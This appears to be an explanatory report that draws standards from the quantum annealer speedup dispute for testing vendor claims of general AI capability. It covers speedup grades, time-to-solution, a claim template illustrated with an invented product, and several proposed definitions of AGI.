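# How to tell narrow AI capability from general capability: standards drawn from the quantum annealer dispute

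## The annealer dispute and what it has to do with claims of general AI

A quantum annealer is a special-purpose machine that looks for low-energy states of a network of interacting quantum bits, or qubits. People use it for optimisation problems, such as scheduling, and for simulating magnetic materials. D-Wave, founded in Canada in 1999, released the first commercial annealer in 2011. Physicists and computer scientists have argued ever since about whether these machines solve problems faster than ordinary computers. The answer has depended on what "faster" meant, which ordinary method the testers compared the machine with, which problems they picked and how they counted the running time.

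Claims about AI raise a similar difficulty when a vendor shows good results on some tasks and concludes that its system is general. A recent example is the talk of an "AGI (artificial general intelligence) era" around OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. General capability means performance at a stated level across a broad, declared range of tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. Narrow capability means good performance only on certain kinds of task, or only after preparation for them. The same few good results can come from either. The annealer dispute is useful here because it is a long, well-documented case of people working out how far a limited set of tests can support a broad claim. Applying its lessons to AI is an analogy, though, not an accepted standard among AI evaluators.

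### What a quantum annealer does

An annealer works on Ising problems. An Ising problem has N variables called spins, each with the value +1 or −1, and a fixed number called a coupling for certain pairs of spins. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, write the energy of an arrangement of spins as

E = −Σ hᵢsᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here sᵢ is the value of spin i, hᵢ is a local field that favours one value for that spin, and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between spins i and j. A positive coupling lowers the energy when its two spins agree, and a negative coupling lowers it when they differ. Each set of fields and couplings is a problem instance. Solving it means finding the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy, called the ground state.

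In a spin glass, the couplings have mixed signs in a disordered pattern, so no arrangement of spins satisfies all of them. For example, suppose three spins have no local fields, and the coupling is +1 between spins 1 and 2, +1 between spins 2 and 3, and −1 between spins 1 and 3. The two positive couplings favour three equal spins, while the negative one favours opposite values for spins 1 and 3. Of the eight possible arrangements, six have energy −1 and two have energy +3. None reaches −3, the energy if every coupling were satisfied. Anyone can check eight arrangements by hand, but the D-Wave machine that Rønnow and colleagues tested had 503 working qubits, which allow more than 10¹⁵¹ arrangements. On the hardest instances, every known classical algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the number of spins.

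Simulated annealing is an ordinary computer method for the same problem. The program starts from a random arrangement at a high simulated temperature T. It goes through the spins in turn and calculates how much flipping each one would change the energy. It accepts any flip that lowers the energy. It accepts a flip that raises the energy by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T), which lets it escape arrangements that no single flip can improve but that are not the best. The temperature falls as the program runs. In the runs of Rønnow and colleagues with couplings of plus or minus one, 1/T rose from 0.1 to 3. In the three-spin example, the program would accept the step from −1 up to +3 with a probability of 67% at the start of such a run and about six in a million at the end. By then it almost never accepts a flip that raises the energy, so it can get stuck in an arrangement that is not the best.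 Researchers therefore run the program many times and keep the best result.

*Quantum Annealing in the Transverse Ising Model* (Kadowaki and Nishimori, 1998) replaced the temperature in simulated annealing with a magnetic field. The field is perpendicular to the direction along which the spins are measured as +1 or −1. While the field is strong, the network is in an equal quantum superposition of all arrangements. As the field weakens, the couplings between spins dominate, and if the change is slow enough, the network ends in the ground state. It can tunnel through an energy barrier that simulated annealing would have to climb. Kadowaki and Nishimori solved the equations numerically for networks of eight spins. Given the same schedule, the quantum version ended in the ground state with higher probability than simulated annealing in almost all cases. This was encouraging, but it did not measure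 speed. Eight spins have only 256 arrangements, and the units of time in the two calculations were arbitrary.

D-Wave builds its spins from superconducting loops and cools them to within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. Heat and imprecise couplings still disturb the process, so the arrangement each run returns is often good but not guaranteed to be the best.

Many problems that have nothing to do with magnets can be written in Ising form. *Quantum Annealing* (Abel, Constantin and Nutricati, 2026) gives the example of a square classroom in which half the students are ill and as few of them as possible should sit next to a healthy one. Each desk becomes a spin, with +1 for an ill student. One set of terms adds energy for every ill student beside a healthy one, and another term adds energy if the two groups are unequal in number. This last term links every desk to every other.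 Each qubit in the 2013 D-Wave Two connects to at most six others, so a large classroom needs a chain of several qubits to represent a single desk.

An annealer is a general problem solver in the sense that it accepts a huge variety of problems once someone has translated them. But accepting a problem is different from solving it well, and Abel and colleagues find no evidence of a universal quantum advantage on real-world optimisation. The two are even easier to confuse when evaluating AI. A language model accepts any question a person can type, with no translation, so people can mistake the range of questions it accepts for the range it can answer well.

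### How to measure a speedup

Rønnow and colleagues define speedup as a ratio:

S(N) = C(N)/Q(N)

The speedup S is C(N)/Q(N), where C(N) is the time a classical method needs for a problem of size N and Q(N) is the time the quantum device needs. If the classical method takes 92 milliseconds and the device takes 9.2, S is 10. Each time is measured for a specific algorithm on a specific machine, so a different classical method gives a different S. Rønnow and colleagues name several grades of speedup based on which classical method is used for C(N).

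How the speedup changes with problem size N matters more than its value at any single size. If the speedup is 10 at one size and still 10 at four times that size, the device is faster by a constant factor, which a faster ordinary chip might match. If the speedup grows to 40, and the growth remains after correcting for the extra hardware that a bigger problem uses on the device, the quantum method may scale better. Testers can only measure sizes that fit on today's machine, so any statement about larger problems is an extrapolation.

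Since an annealer may miss the ground state on any given run, its time for a problem needs a definition too. The usual one is time to solution, the total running time needed to find the right answer at least once with a stated probability p, usually 99%. Let s be the chance that a single run succeeds. One run fails with probability 1 − s, and R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − s)ᴿ. Setting the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − s)ᴿ, equal to p and solving for R gives

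R = log(1 − p)/log(1 − s), rounded up to a whole number.

If each run succeeds with probability s = 0.01 and the target probability of at least one success is p = 0.99, the formula gives 458.2, which rounds up to 459 runs. The shortest run on the D-Wave Two lasted 20 microseconds, so the time to solution is 459 × 20 microseconds, or about 9.2 milliseconds. This excludes the time to program the device and read out the answers. After 100 runs, the chance of at least one success is only 63%, although people often guess that 100 runs are enough for a success rate of one in a hundred. The number of runs needed depends heavily on s, falling to 7 at s = 0.5 and rising to 4,603 at s = 0.001.

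To estimate s for an instance, Rønnow and colleagues first found its true lowest energy with an exact algorithm, then ran the annealing at least 1,000 times and counted how often it reached that energy. The success rate varied widely between instances. A published speedup is therefore a summary over many instances, and researchers choose both the instances and the way to summarise them.

### The dispute from 2011 to 2026

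D-Wave announced the 128-qubit D-Wave One in May 2011. The 512-qubit D-Wave Two followed in 2013, and the first published speed comparison with ordinary software came out that May. In 2014 Rønnow and colleagues reported no evidence of speedup across their full set of random spin glasses, and inconclusive results on subsets. In December 2015 a Google team reported a very large advantage on a set of hard problems. In March 2025 D-Wave's physicists and their collaborators published a simulation of magnetic materials that they said was beyond the reach of classical methods. That same month, Mauron and Carleo (2025) presented classical simulations of part of it in *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*. On 21 August 2026, Hernández (2026) reported in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* that classical computation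 was more accurate than the annealer for some spin glasses. The latest paper in the dispute, *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026), is dated 3 September 2026. Wiersema matched the annealer's accuracy on selected cases and wrote that his findings "sharpen, rather than settle" the question.

### How the two subjects correspond

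Speedup in the annealer dispute corresponds to generality in AI, and neither is observed directly. A physicist times the device on problem instances that fit on the chip and infers how it would perform on larger ones. An AI evaluator scores a system on some tasks and infers how it would perform on the task population, meaning the whole range of tasks the claim covers. In both cases, the argument is over whether the measurements support the inference.

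The classical method in the speedup ratio corresponds to the comparator in an AI evaluation, the person, program or machine against which a system's result is measured. In either field, a weak comparator makes a new system look better than it is. Rønnow and colleagues point out that anyone can get a speedup "trivially" by picking a poor classical algorithm. An AI system can likewise look impressive when compared with hurried amateurs or last year's software.

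Problem instances correspond to test tasks, which AI developers usually draw from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Random spin glasses are a convenient test for an annealer because they fit the layout of its chip, but Rønnow and colleagues warn that they may not be the most relevant problems for practical use. Benchmark tasks are also convenient because they tend to be short and self-contained, with answers that a program can mark, but much paid work has none of these properties.

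The settings of an annealer correspond to the harness of an AI system, the software around a model that controls its tools, memory between steps and context management. An annealer's operator chooses how long each run lasts, how many runs to make and how many equivalent encodings of the problem to use. Using several encodings helps average out errors in the couplings. These choices can produce a false speedup. If every run is longer than small problems need, the device wastes time on them, and its total time seems to grow only slowly with problem size. The ratio of a well-tuned classical method's time to the annealer's time then rises with problem size for reasons unrelated to quantum physics.

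The formula for repeated runs applies to AI almost unchanged. A system that completes a task on 1% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of completing it at least once in 459 attempts. Whether this counts as being able to do the task depends on how much work it takes to find a successful attempt. For an annealer it takes almost no work, because a computer can calculate the energy of every returned spin arrangement and keep the one with the lowest. Proofs that a computer can check are nearly as easy to sort through. But if the task is to write a legal brief, someone has to read up to 459 briefs to find a good one.

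### Where the likeness is weak

Two people who agree on the instances, the classical method, and how to count and summarise time will calculate the same speedup. Similar agreement would not give them a single natural number for generality. Suppose two systems are tested on ten kinds of task. The first scores 90 on five kinds and 10 on the others, and the second scores 50 on all ten, so their averages are equal. If the required score is 40, the first system passes on five kinds and the second on all ten. If it is 60, the first still passes on five and the second on none. Which system is more general therefore depends on a threshold that somebody has to set beforehand, and careful measurement cannot determine it. The annealer dispute offers little help with that choice, because all sides knew from the design that the machine was special-purpose and argued about how fast it was at its speciality.

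AI systems are also compared with people, whose performance is harder to reproduce than a program's. Rønnow and colleagues named their processor and made their simulated annealing code available, so anyone who doubts their classical times can run the program again. Nobody can rerun a group of human experts in the same way, because people differ in skill, get tired and work harder for better pay. Their results can also depend on whether they had ten minutes or a week. Unlike simulated annealing, human ability is often part of the claim being tested, because many definitions of general capability refer to what people can do.

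The third difference is in which verdicts go out of date. Better classical methods have tended to undo speedup claims. Rønnow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a speedup over known algorithms might be short-lived, and calculations by Mauron and Carleo, and by Wiersema, weaken D-Wave's 2025 simulation claim but do not overturn it. Wiersema's simulations took hundreds of GPU hours, while the annealer needs seconds, and he thinks the largest and hardest instances would still take too much computation with his present method. Even so, someone who had sided with the sceptics at each stage of the annealer dispute would have been right fairly often.

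Betting against new claims, which worked in the annealer dispute, would have gone badly in AI, because newer models have often passed the tests that critics of earlier models presented as lasting limits. In the annealer dispute, the classical methods used for comparison improved, which weakened the claim. In AI, the systems being tested have improved very fast, while the human comparators have hardly changed. A finding that a certain model failed a certain task stays true of that model, but it becomes outdated when people repeat it a year later as a fact about AI. An evaluator who learned only suspicion from that dispute would be well protected against inflated claims but would keep underrating new systems.

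## Split the vendor's sentence into separate claims and grade each one

In 2013 D-Wave's founder, Geordie Rose, said that his company had built a quantum computer that was "better at something than any other option available". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *D-Wave: Truth finally starts to emerge* (2013) that ordinary software already beat the machine on the problem it was built for. Many of his readers responded by asking whether a later machine might be faster, whether a different set of problems might suit the existing one better, and whether Google had made a sensible purchase. Rose's claim would still be false even if the answer to all three questions were yes.

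A sentence like "our quantum computer is faster" usually contains three claims. The quantum claim is that the device uses quantum effects to compute. The speed claim is that it beats classical methods. The usefulness claim is that it helps with problems customers have. D-Wave made all three claims together in March 2025, when its press release *Beyond Classical* announced "Quantum Supremacy on Useful, Real-World Problem". "Supremacy" usually refers to a computation that classical machines can't feasibly perform.

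Any of the three can be true while the others are false. A laptop's transistors depend on quantum mechanics, but a laptop is not a quantum computer. And if an annealer were faster than all classical software, its speed might still come from a well-made special-purpose chip rather than from quantum physics, as Aaronson points out in *Insert D-Wave Post Here*.

### Whether the device was quantum

Boixo, Rønnow and colleagues (2013), in *Quantum annealing with more than one hundred qubits*, tried to infer from the D-Wave One's answers how it worked. They made 1,000 random spin glasses for its 108 working qubits, ran each one 1,000 times and recorded how often the machine found the ground state. They gave the same instances to three programs on ordinary computers. The first was simulated annealing, the second followed the motion of small classical magnets, and the third was simulated quantum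 annealing, which imitates the statistics of a quantum annealer by replacing each spin with a row of linked copies and updating them at random.

The D-Wave One solved some instances almost every time and others almost never, with few in between. Simulated quantum annealing showed the same split, while simulated annealing solved most instances at intermediate rates. The problems that were hard for the machine were also mostly hard for simulated quantum annealing. Because of calibration errors, the machine's results did not match perfectly when the team encoded the same problem in different ways. The results of simulated quantum annealing matched the machine's nearly as closely as the machine's own results matched each other.

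Within weeks, Smolin and Smith reproduced the two humps with a purely classical model in *Classical signature of quantum annealing* (2013). Wang and colleagues replied in *Comment on: "Classical signature of quantum annealing"* (2013) that the humps had never been the only evidence. The success rates of Smolin and Smith's model correlated only weakly with the machine's.

The next classical model did much better. *How "Quantum" is the D-Wave Machine?* (Shin, Smith and colleagues, 2014) modeled each qubit as a compass needle that can point in any direction in a plane. The needles are subject to the same fields and couplings as the qubits, on the same schedule. At each step, the program proposes a random new angle for each needle and accepts or rejects it by the rule used in simulated annealing. Each needle has its own direction, so the model contains no entanglement, the quantum condition in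 which the joint state of a group of qubits can't be described by listing the state of each one. The model's success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the machine's, slightly higher than simulated quantum annealing had achieved, and 0.99 with those of simulated quantum annealing.

Shin and colleagues could also explain the two humps without quantum physics. While the field is strong, the needles have very few stable arrangements to settle into, so they start almost the same way on every run. After that, the program mostly just moves toward lower energy, so it solves a given instance on nearly every run or almost none. Simulated annealing picks at random among many arrangements early on, so its success rates tend to fall in the middle.

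This seriously weakened the 2013 argument, which had worked by elimination. Fitting a quantum model well and two classical models badly is evidence for the quantum model only until someone writes a better classical one. Shin and colleagues conceded that it may never be possible to rule out every classical explanation, but thought it important to rule out a good range of them.

Other physicists then looked for problems on which the needle model would fail. *Consistency Tests of Classical and Quantum Models for a Quantum Annealer* (2014) compared several classical models and a quantum one using a test designed for this purpose. Shin, Smith and colleagues replied in *Comment on "Distinguishing Classical and Quantum Models for the D-Wave Device"* (2014) that their model was "extremely rudimentary" and had never been meant as an exact description. With simple control errors added, it reproduced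 the supposedly quantum behaviour. *Reexamining classical and quantum models for the D-Wave One processor* (Albash, Rønnow and colleagues, 2014) reported that further tests on up to 20 qubits overcame this objection.

Albash and colleagues went back to the original 1,000 spin glasses and looked at the machine's wrong answers as well as its right ones. For each instance, they compared how often the machine and each model ended at each energy. Neither the needle model nor simulated quantum annealing matched the machine as well as it matched itself, although the two models still matched each other closely. So the evidence that had seemed to strongly support a quantum explanation in 2013 fitted neither side's model when measured more finely.

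Better evidence came from small groups of qubits. In *Entanglement in a quantum annealing processor* (2014), Lanting, Przybysz and colleagues, most of them at D-Wave, measured the energy levels of two-qubit and eight-qubit systems on a chip and reported entanglement in both. *Reexamination of the evidence for entanglement in the D-Wave processor* (2015) tested the needle model against a related experiment. The model produced only one peak in the tunnelling rate, in the wrong place, whereas the quantum equations give several.

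Boixo, Smelyanskiy and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Role of Multiqubit Tunneling in a Quantum Annealer*, found a test on which the quantum and classical explanations predicted opposite results. They built a 16-qubit problem from two clusters of eight. It contains a trap, because the fields pull one cluster the wrong way early in the run. To get out, its eight spins must reverse together, either by climbing over an energy barrier or tunnelling through it. Heat helps with climbing, so the needle model succeeds more often as the temperature rises. The quantum equations predict less success at higher temperatures, and this is what happened on the D-Wave Two. The noise settings in those equations came from separate measurements on single qubits, so nobody had adjusted them to fit the result. On larger problems containing the same trap, up to 200 qubits, each extra 100 qubits cut the machine's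 success rate by a factor of about 3 and the needle model's by about 16.

In *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?*, the Google team of Denchev, Boixo and colleagues (2016) wrote that the debate over computationally relevant tunnelling had been settled in the affirmative. The team had an interest in that conclusion, but Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues (2016), whose results undercut Google's speed advantage, also accepted the tunnelling in *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems*. *Coherent quantum annealing in a programmable 2000-qubit Ising chain* (2022) later extended the evidence to a much larger system, a chain of 2,000 qubits. In fast runs, the number of errors did not depend on temperature and agreed with quantum theory for a system isolated from its surroundings. Classical models can still reproduce some aspects of how those errors are distributed.

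None of this established the speed claim. The chain is a good test of quantum behaviour because physicists can solve it exactly, which also means nobody needs an annealer to solve it. Boixo and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they did not claim a quantum speedup, only a step towards a "physical speedup", an advantage over a hypothetical version of the same hardware that obeys classical physics.

The early evidence for the quantum claim counted against the speed claim. Simulated quantum annealing runs on an ordinary computer, so the better it predicts the annealer's results, Aaronson argued, the less hope there is that the annealer's advantage will keep growing with problem size. Any remaining advantage would be a constant factor. Denchev and colleagues later found roughly this on their crafted problem. Running time grew similarly for both methods, but the annealer was faster by a constant factor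 of up to 100 million. They replied, reasonably, that a constant that large can be worth having. The D-Wave One had also been faster than simulated quantum annealing in 2013, but it was slower than plain simulated annealing. The paper in which Boixo and colleagues supported the quantum claim also contradicted the speed claim. They timed the D-Wave One at about 15 microseconds on a typical 108-qubit instance, while well-tuned simulated annealing took 4.3 microseconds on an eight-core processor and 0.8 on a graphics chip.

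### Five grades of speedup

The speed claim is itself several claims, depending on which classical method the device has to beat. Rønnow and colleagues distinguish five grades.

A provable speedup comes with a proof that no classical algorithm can do better. An example is Grover's algorithm for finding a marked item in an unsorted list. With a million items, it needs on the order of a thousand lookups, while any classical method needs on the order of a million. The proof assumes that looking items up is the only way to learn about them.

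A strong speedup is an advantage over the best possible classical algorithm, whether or not anyone has found that algorithm. Mandrà and colleagues give Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring whole numbers as an example. Its running time grows as a power of the number of digits, and the running time of every known classical method grows faster. But nobody has proved that a quick classical method cannot exist, so Rønnow and colleagues are more careful about calling this a strong speedup.

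An unqualified "speedup" means an advantage over the best classical algorithm available. Shor's algorithm meets this standard, given the classical algorithms known today. To assign this grade, people have to agree on which classical algorithm is best, and the answer can change from year to year and differ between research communities.

A potential speedup is an advantage over a particular algorithm or set of algorithms. For instance, a quantum computer could simulate a changing quantum system exponentially faster than a classical program that integrates Schrödinger's equation directly. Rose claimed plain speedup with the words "any other option available", but the result in the news that May was a potential speedup, by a factor of about 3,600, over CPLEX, a general-purpose commercial package.

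Finally, a limited speedup is an advantage over a classical algorithm that takes the same approach as the quantum one, such as simulated annealing for a quantum annealer. This comparison suits a physicist who wants to know whether quantum effects improve annealing, but not a customer, who can use any software that works.

After Google's December 2015 result, in which the D-Wave 2X was about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing, Mandrà and colleagues divided limited speedup into three types. A limited sequential speedup is an advantage over methods that, like annealing, steadily raise or lower one setting during a run. A limited nontailored speedup is an advantage over the best general-purpose method, sequential or not. A limited tailored speedup is an advantage over the best method that exploits the structure of the particular problem, a comparison they consider slightly unfair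 to the annealer. On Google's problem, the D-Wave 2X achieved only a limited sequential speedup, because both tailored and nontailored classical methods scaled better than it did.

The "100 million times faster" result is a limited sequential speedup, so it does not show that quantum computers have overtaken ordinary ones. Denchev and colleagues wrote that "one cannot claim a quantum speedup". The experiment was still informative, even though other software kept up. Mandrà and colleagues called it the first notable "success story" for quantum annealing because it showed what sort of problem tunnelling helps with.

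### Whether it helps customers

Denchev and colleagues list three conditions a problem must meet to be worth giving to an annealer. Its solution has to be valuable or interesting, the problem has to fit on hardware that someone can build soon, and the annealer has to solve it faster. Google had designed its test problem to make simulated annealing fail, so the result could provide little evidence about the first condition.

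In *A Reality Check on Quantum Optimisation* (2026), Safi, Wintersperger and colleagues tested D-Wave's annealers on real Siemens scheduling problems, which involve dividing jobs among production machines. Their simpler formulation needs one variable for each job-machine pair. With up to about 100 to 120 variables, the annealer often returned valid schedules, and often the best known ones. The largest Siemens instance, with 32 machines and 256 jobs, needs 8,192 variables.

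D-Wave also sells hybrid solvers, which run mostly on ordinary computers and send parts of a problem to the quantum chip. Visani, Reale and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Annealing for Protein Side-Chain Optimization*, tested one of these solvers on 40 problems from protein design. On 37 of them, the best of five 5-second runs matched or beat every result from Gurobi, a leading commercial solver that was given up to four hours. This is good evidence that the product is useful, but weak evidence about the quantum chip, which was in use for only 0.63% of the running time, or about 0.03 seconds per run. D-Wave does not disclose what the classical part does, so Visani and colleagues do not credit the chip alone. They also had not yet compared the solver with the specialised simulated annealing program that protein designers already use.

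Success on one customer's problem does not guarantee success on another's. Quinton, Myhr and colleagues (2025) found that D-Wave's hybrid solver was at its best on problems with a quadratic objective, but did worse than classical solvers at deciding which power stations to run (*Quantum annealing applications, challenges and limitations for optimisation problems*).

### Grades of generality

A vendor who says "our model is a general intelligence that can do your work" is also making three claims. The first, about mechanism, is that the system reasons in some general way and does not merely recall similar examples. The second is that it performs well across many kinds of task, and the third is that customers will get value from it. As with annealers, evidence about mechanism cannot stand in for evidence about performance. A system that really reasons through a puzzle may still be unable to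 run a payroll. Likewise, a critic who shows that a system solved some tasks by recall has not shown that it does other tasks badly.

The performance claim can be graded by what would make it false. The four grades below adapt the speedup grades by analogy. AI evaluators have not adopted them as a standard.

The lowest claim, which resembles limited speedup, is that the system is better than its predecessor under equal conditions. Both versions get the same tasks, harness and budget, so any difference comes from the model. If the old version completes 40% of the tasks and the new one 55%, the model has improved, but both versions could still be narrow.

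The next stronger claim is that the system performs well on chosen benchmarks. Like a potential speedup, this depends on someone's choice, here the choice of tasks. The vendor may have picked the benchmarks on which the system does best, or prepared the system for them. A score of 90% on five benchmarks therefore establishes performance only on those five.

The third grade is good performance on a fresh sample from a declared task population. Someone first states what range of tasks the claim covers, and then draws test tasks from it that the vendor has not seen. This is the lowest grade that supports the word "general", because it is the first at which a result can be extended to tasks nobody tested. The broader the declared population, the more general the capability the result supports.

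The highest grade is matching the best specialists across that population. This corresponds to plain speedup, with the system compared to the best available person or specialised program for each kind of task. A system that does acceptable work in 20 occupations but is second-rate in all of them could reach the third grade and miss this one. It would still have general capability, at a lower level, and a critic who dismissed it because an accountant is better at accounting would be using the wrong grade.

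Claims of general capability have no practical counterpart to a provable speedup. Mathematicians can prove a speedup for Grover's problem because they can state the problem completely. Nobody can define a good legal brief or a well-run project precisely enough to prove that a system will always produce one, and the tasks change as work changes. Proofs are available for some narrow programs, such as one that sorts lists, because the task is narrow. For a broad population of tasks, a tester can only sample. If a system succeeds at all of 300 tasks drawn at random, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of the population, but this result doesn't apply to tasks outside that population.

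### A template with five blanks

A vendor's sentence can be tested once it is written in this form: on tasks from *this population*, the system reaches *this level*, judged against *this comparator*, within *this budget* and after *this preparation*. This report also derives the template from the annealer dispute.

Google's annealer result fits this template well. The population was a family of crafted spin problems with 945 variables. The level was finding the ground state with 99% probability. The comparator was simulated annealing on a single processor core. The budget counted only annealing time, and the preparation was designing the problem around the chip's layout. Stated this way, the result is clearly not about computers in general. Rose's sentence specifies only the comparator. Its "something" leaves the population open until the results are known.

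How the problem was prepared is the easiest part of a claim to forget. Safi and colleagues wrote the same Siemens factory problem in two ways for the same annealer, and the result depended on which version they used. The version with more constraints represented the factory's rules more accurately, but the annealer returned valid schedules only for toy examples of it.

Take an invented AI product, Clerion 3, with the slogan "Does office work as well as your best people." One fair way to fill in the blanks would be:

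- Population: computer tasks that staff in the accounting, legal, personnel and purchasing departments of 50 firms logged last year, each of which took between half an hour and a day.
- Level: reviewers who do not know who did the work accept at least 80% of it without corrections, and at least 70% in every department.
- Comparator: the best specialist, human or software, that a firm could hire for each department.
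- Budget: $50 and four hours per task, including any human help.
- Preparation: the firm's handbook and usual software, with nothing written for the test tasks.

The slogan has at least four readings, and each needs different evidence.

| Reading of the slogan | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Clerion 3 is better at office work than Clerion 2 | Both versions do the same tasks with the same harness, tools and budget |
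| It is good on office benchmarks | Scores on named benchmarks, with budget and preparation stated, and a check that the test tasks were not in its training material |
| It is good at office work | About 400 tasks drawn at random from the firms' logs after the vendor has stopped changing the system |
| It is as good as your best people | About 1,100 such tasks done by Clerion 3 and a similar number by the specialists, with blind review of both |

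The sample sizes come from ordinary statistics. If reviewers accept 82% of 400 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be 78% and the tester has not shown that it reaches 80%. An acceptance rate of 84% would be just enough. The last reading needs more tasks because it compares two uncertain rates. If both are near 85%, measuring the difference to within 3 points takes about 1,100 tasks on each side. No test can show exact equality, so the vendor and the tester also have to agree beforehand on how small a gap counts as "as good as".

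If the vendor publishes only benchmark scores, the slogan is untested at the grade its wording implies, though it may still be true. If a tester runs the 400 tasks and reviewers accept 71%, Clerion 3 has missed the 80% level and the vendor should withdraw the slogan. But a firm that wants first drafts and would be content with 65% has learned that the product is good enough for it.

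## Choose a definition of general capability that a system can fail

A vendor who fills in the template's five blanks still has to decide which tasks "general" covers and what level it requires. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a definition to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. AI would count as AGI once it could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fridman asked whether that might happen within 5 to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. Later in the interview, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*).

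Huang's answer was defensible, but the question was odd. Fridman's test requires only one success in one line of business and sets no limit on failed attempts. A system could pass with a single popular app, while one that did competent work in every department of an office could fail. A yes is therefore very little evidence of how well a system performs across a broad range of tasks.

A useful definition lets people say beforehand what result would make a claim of general capability false. It must also be one that a system could meet. Otherwise sceptics could never be proved wrong, just as vendors can't be when the definition is vague.

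### Definitions based on what people can do

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, point out that this leaves open which tasks and which people. To specify which people, they set five levels of performance. "Emerging" means equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "Exceptional" at least the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A system at any level can be narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A "Competent AGI"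 would match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

Morris and colleagues do not specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high and below 100%. They also write that a tester can show that a system has not reached a given level of AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Suppose a system is competent at 85 tasks out of 100. A supporter can say that it passes most of them, a critic can list the 15 it fails, and both can cite Morris and colleagues.

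The names of the levels also favour vendors. Morris and colleagues classed the 2023 version of ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". A company could truthfully use that label in an advertisement, and few readers would guess how low the level is. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the all-or-nothing split between narrow and general in 2025, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

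*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses points instead of levels. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten domains of ability come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each domain has 10 points, divided among smaller abilities, and the domain scores add up to a total out of 100. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 on these, for a domain score of 7.

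| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Only a score of 100 counts as AGI, so a system can fail. Scores below 100 are harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 overall but zero on memory storage, and so be unable to retain anything it learned. They therefore recommend publishing the whole capability profile. They also concede that other weightings could be reasonable, and that people who grade a system by hand may give it different scores.

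Under this definition, a text-only system could score at most 72 out of 100, however well it reasoned, because it would lose all 20 points for vision and hearing and 8 of the 10 for working memory. A blind professor could not reach 100 either, which suggests that the test covers more than general intelligence requires.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal, compares systems with people directly. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the same private tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary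 education, then calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. An independent party would audit the tasks and results.

Burnell and colleagues count a score below the human median on any of the ten faculties as a significant weakness, and they write that a system which lags behind people on any one of them clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is a much clearer failure condition than "most tasks". In March 2026 they could illustrate it only with three hypothetical systems, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were still lacking.

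Most adults would fail the median rule. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A rule that let one or two faculties fall to the 25th percentile, for example, would be closer to the normal human range.

The two ten-part schemes also differ on workarounds. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, however it remembers things. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model rereads a very long text to make up for missing long-term memory, because this hides the weakness and takes more and more computing over weeks of work. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions might do well on memory under one scheme and badly under the other. Before testing starts, the definition has to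 settle whether such workarounds count.

### A definition based on learning

François Chollet (2019), a machine learning researcher, defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Chollet thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure because, as ARC Prize, the organisation behind his benchmark, explains, developers can raise it with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that matches people's learning efficiency.

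Suppose two systems play a newly invented card game equally well, but one needed 20 practice games and the other two million. A test of skill would give them the same score. If people typically need 30 games, the first system passes Chollet's standard for this game and the second fails. The definition favours people, who learn from few examples, over language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. It is a good test of whether a system will cope with work nobody prepared it for. But a customer who needs documents translated has little reason to care how much text the translator was trained on.

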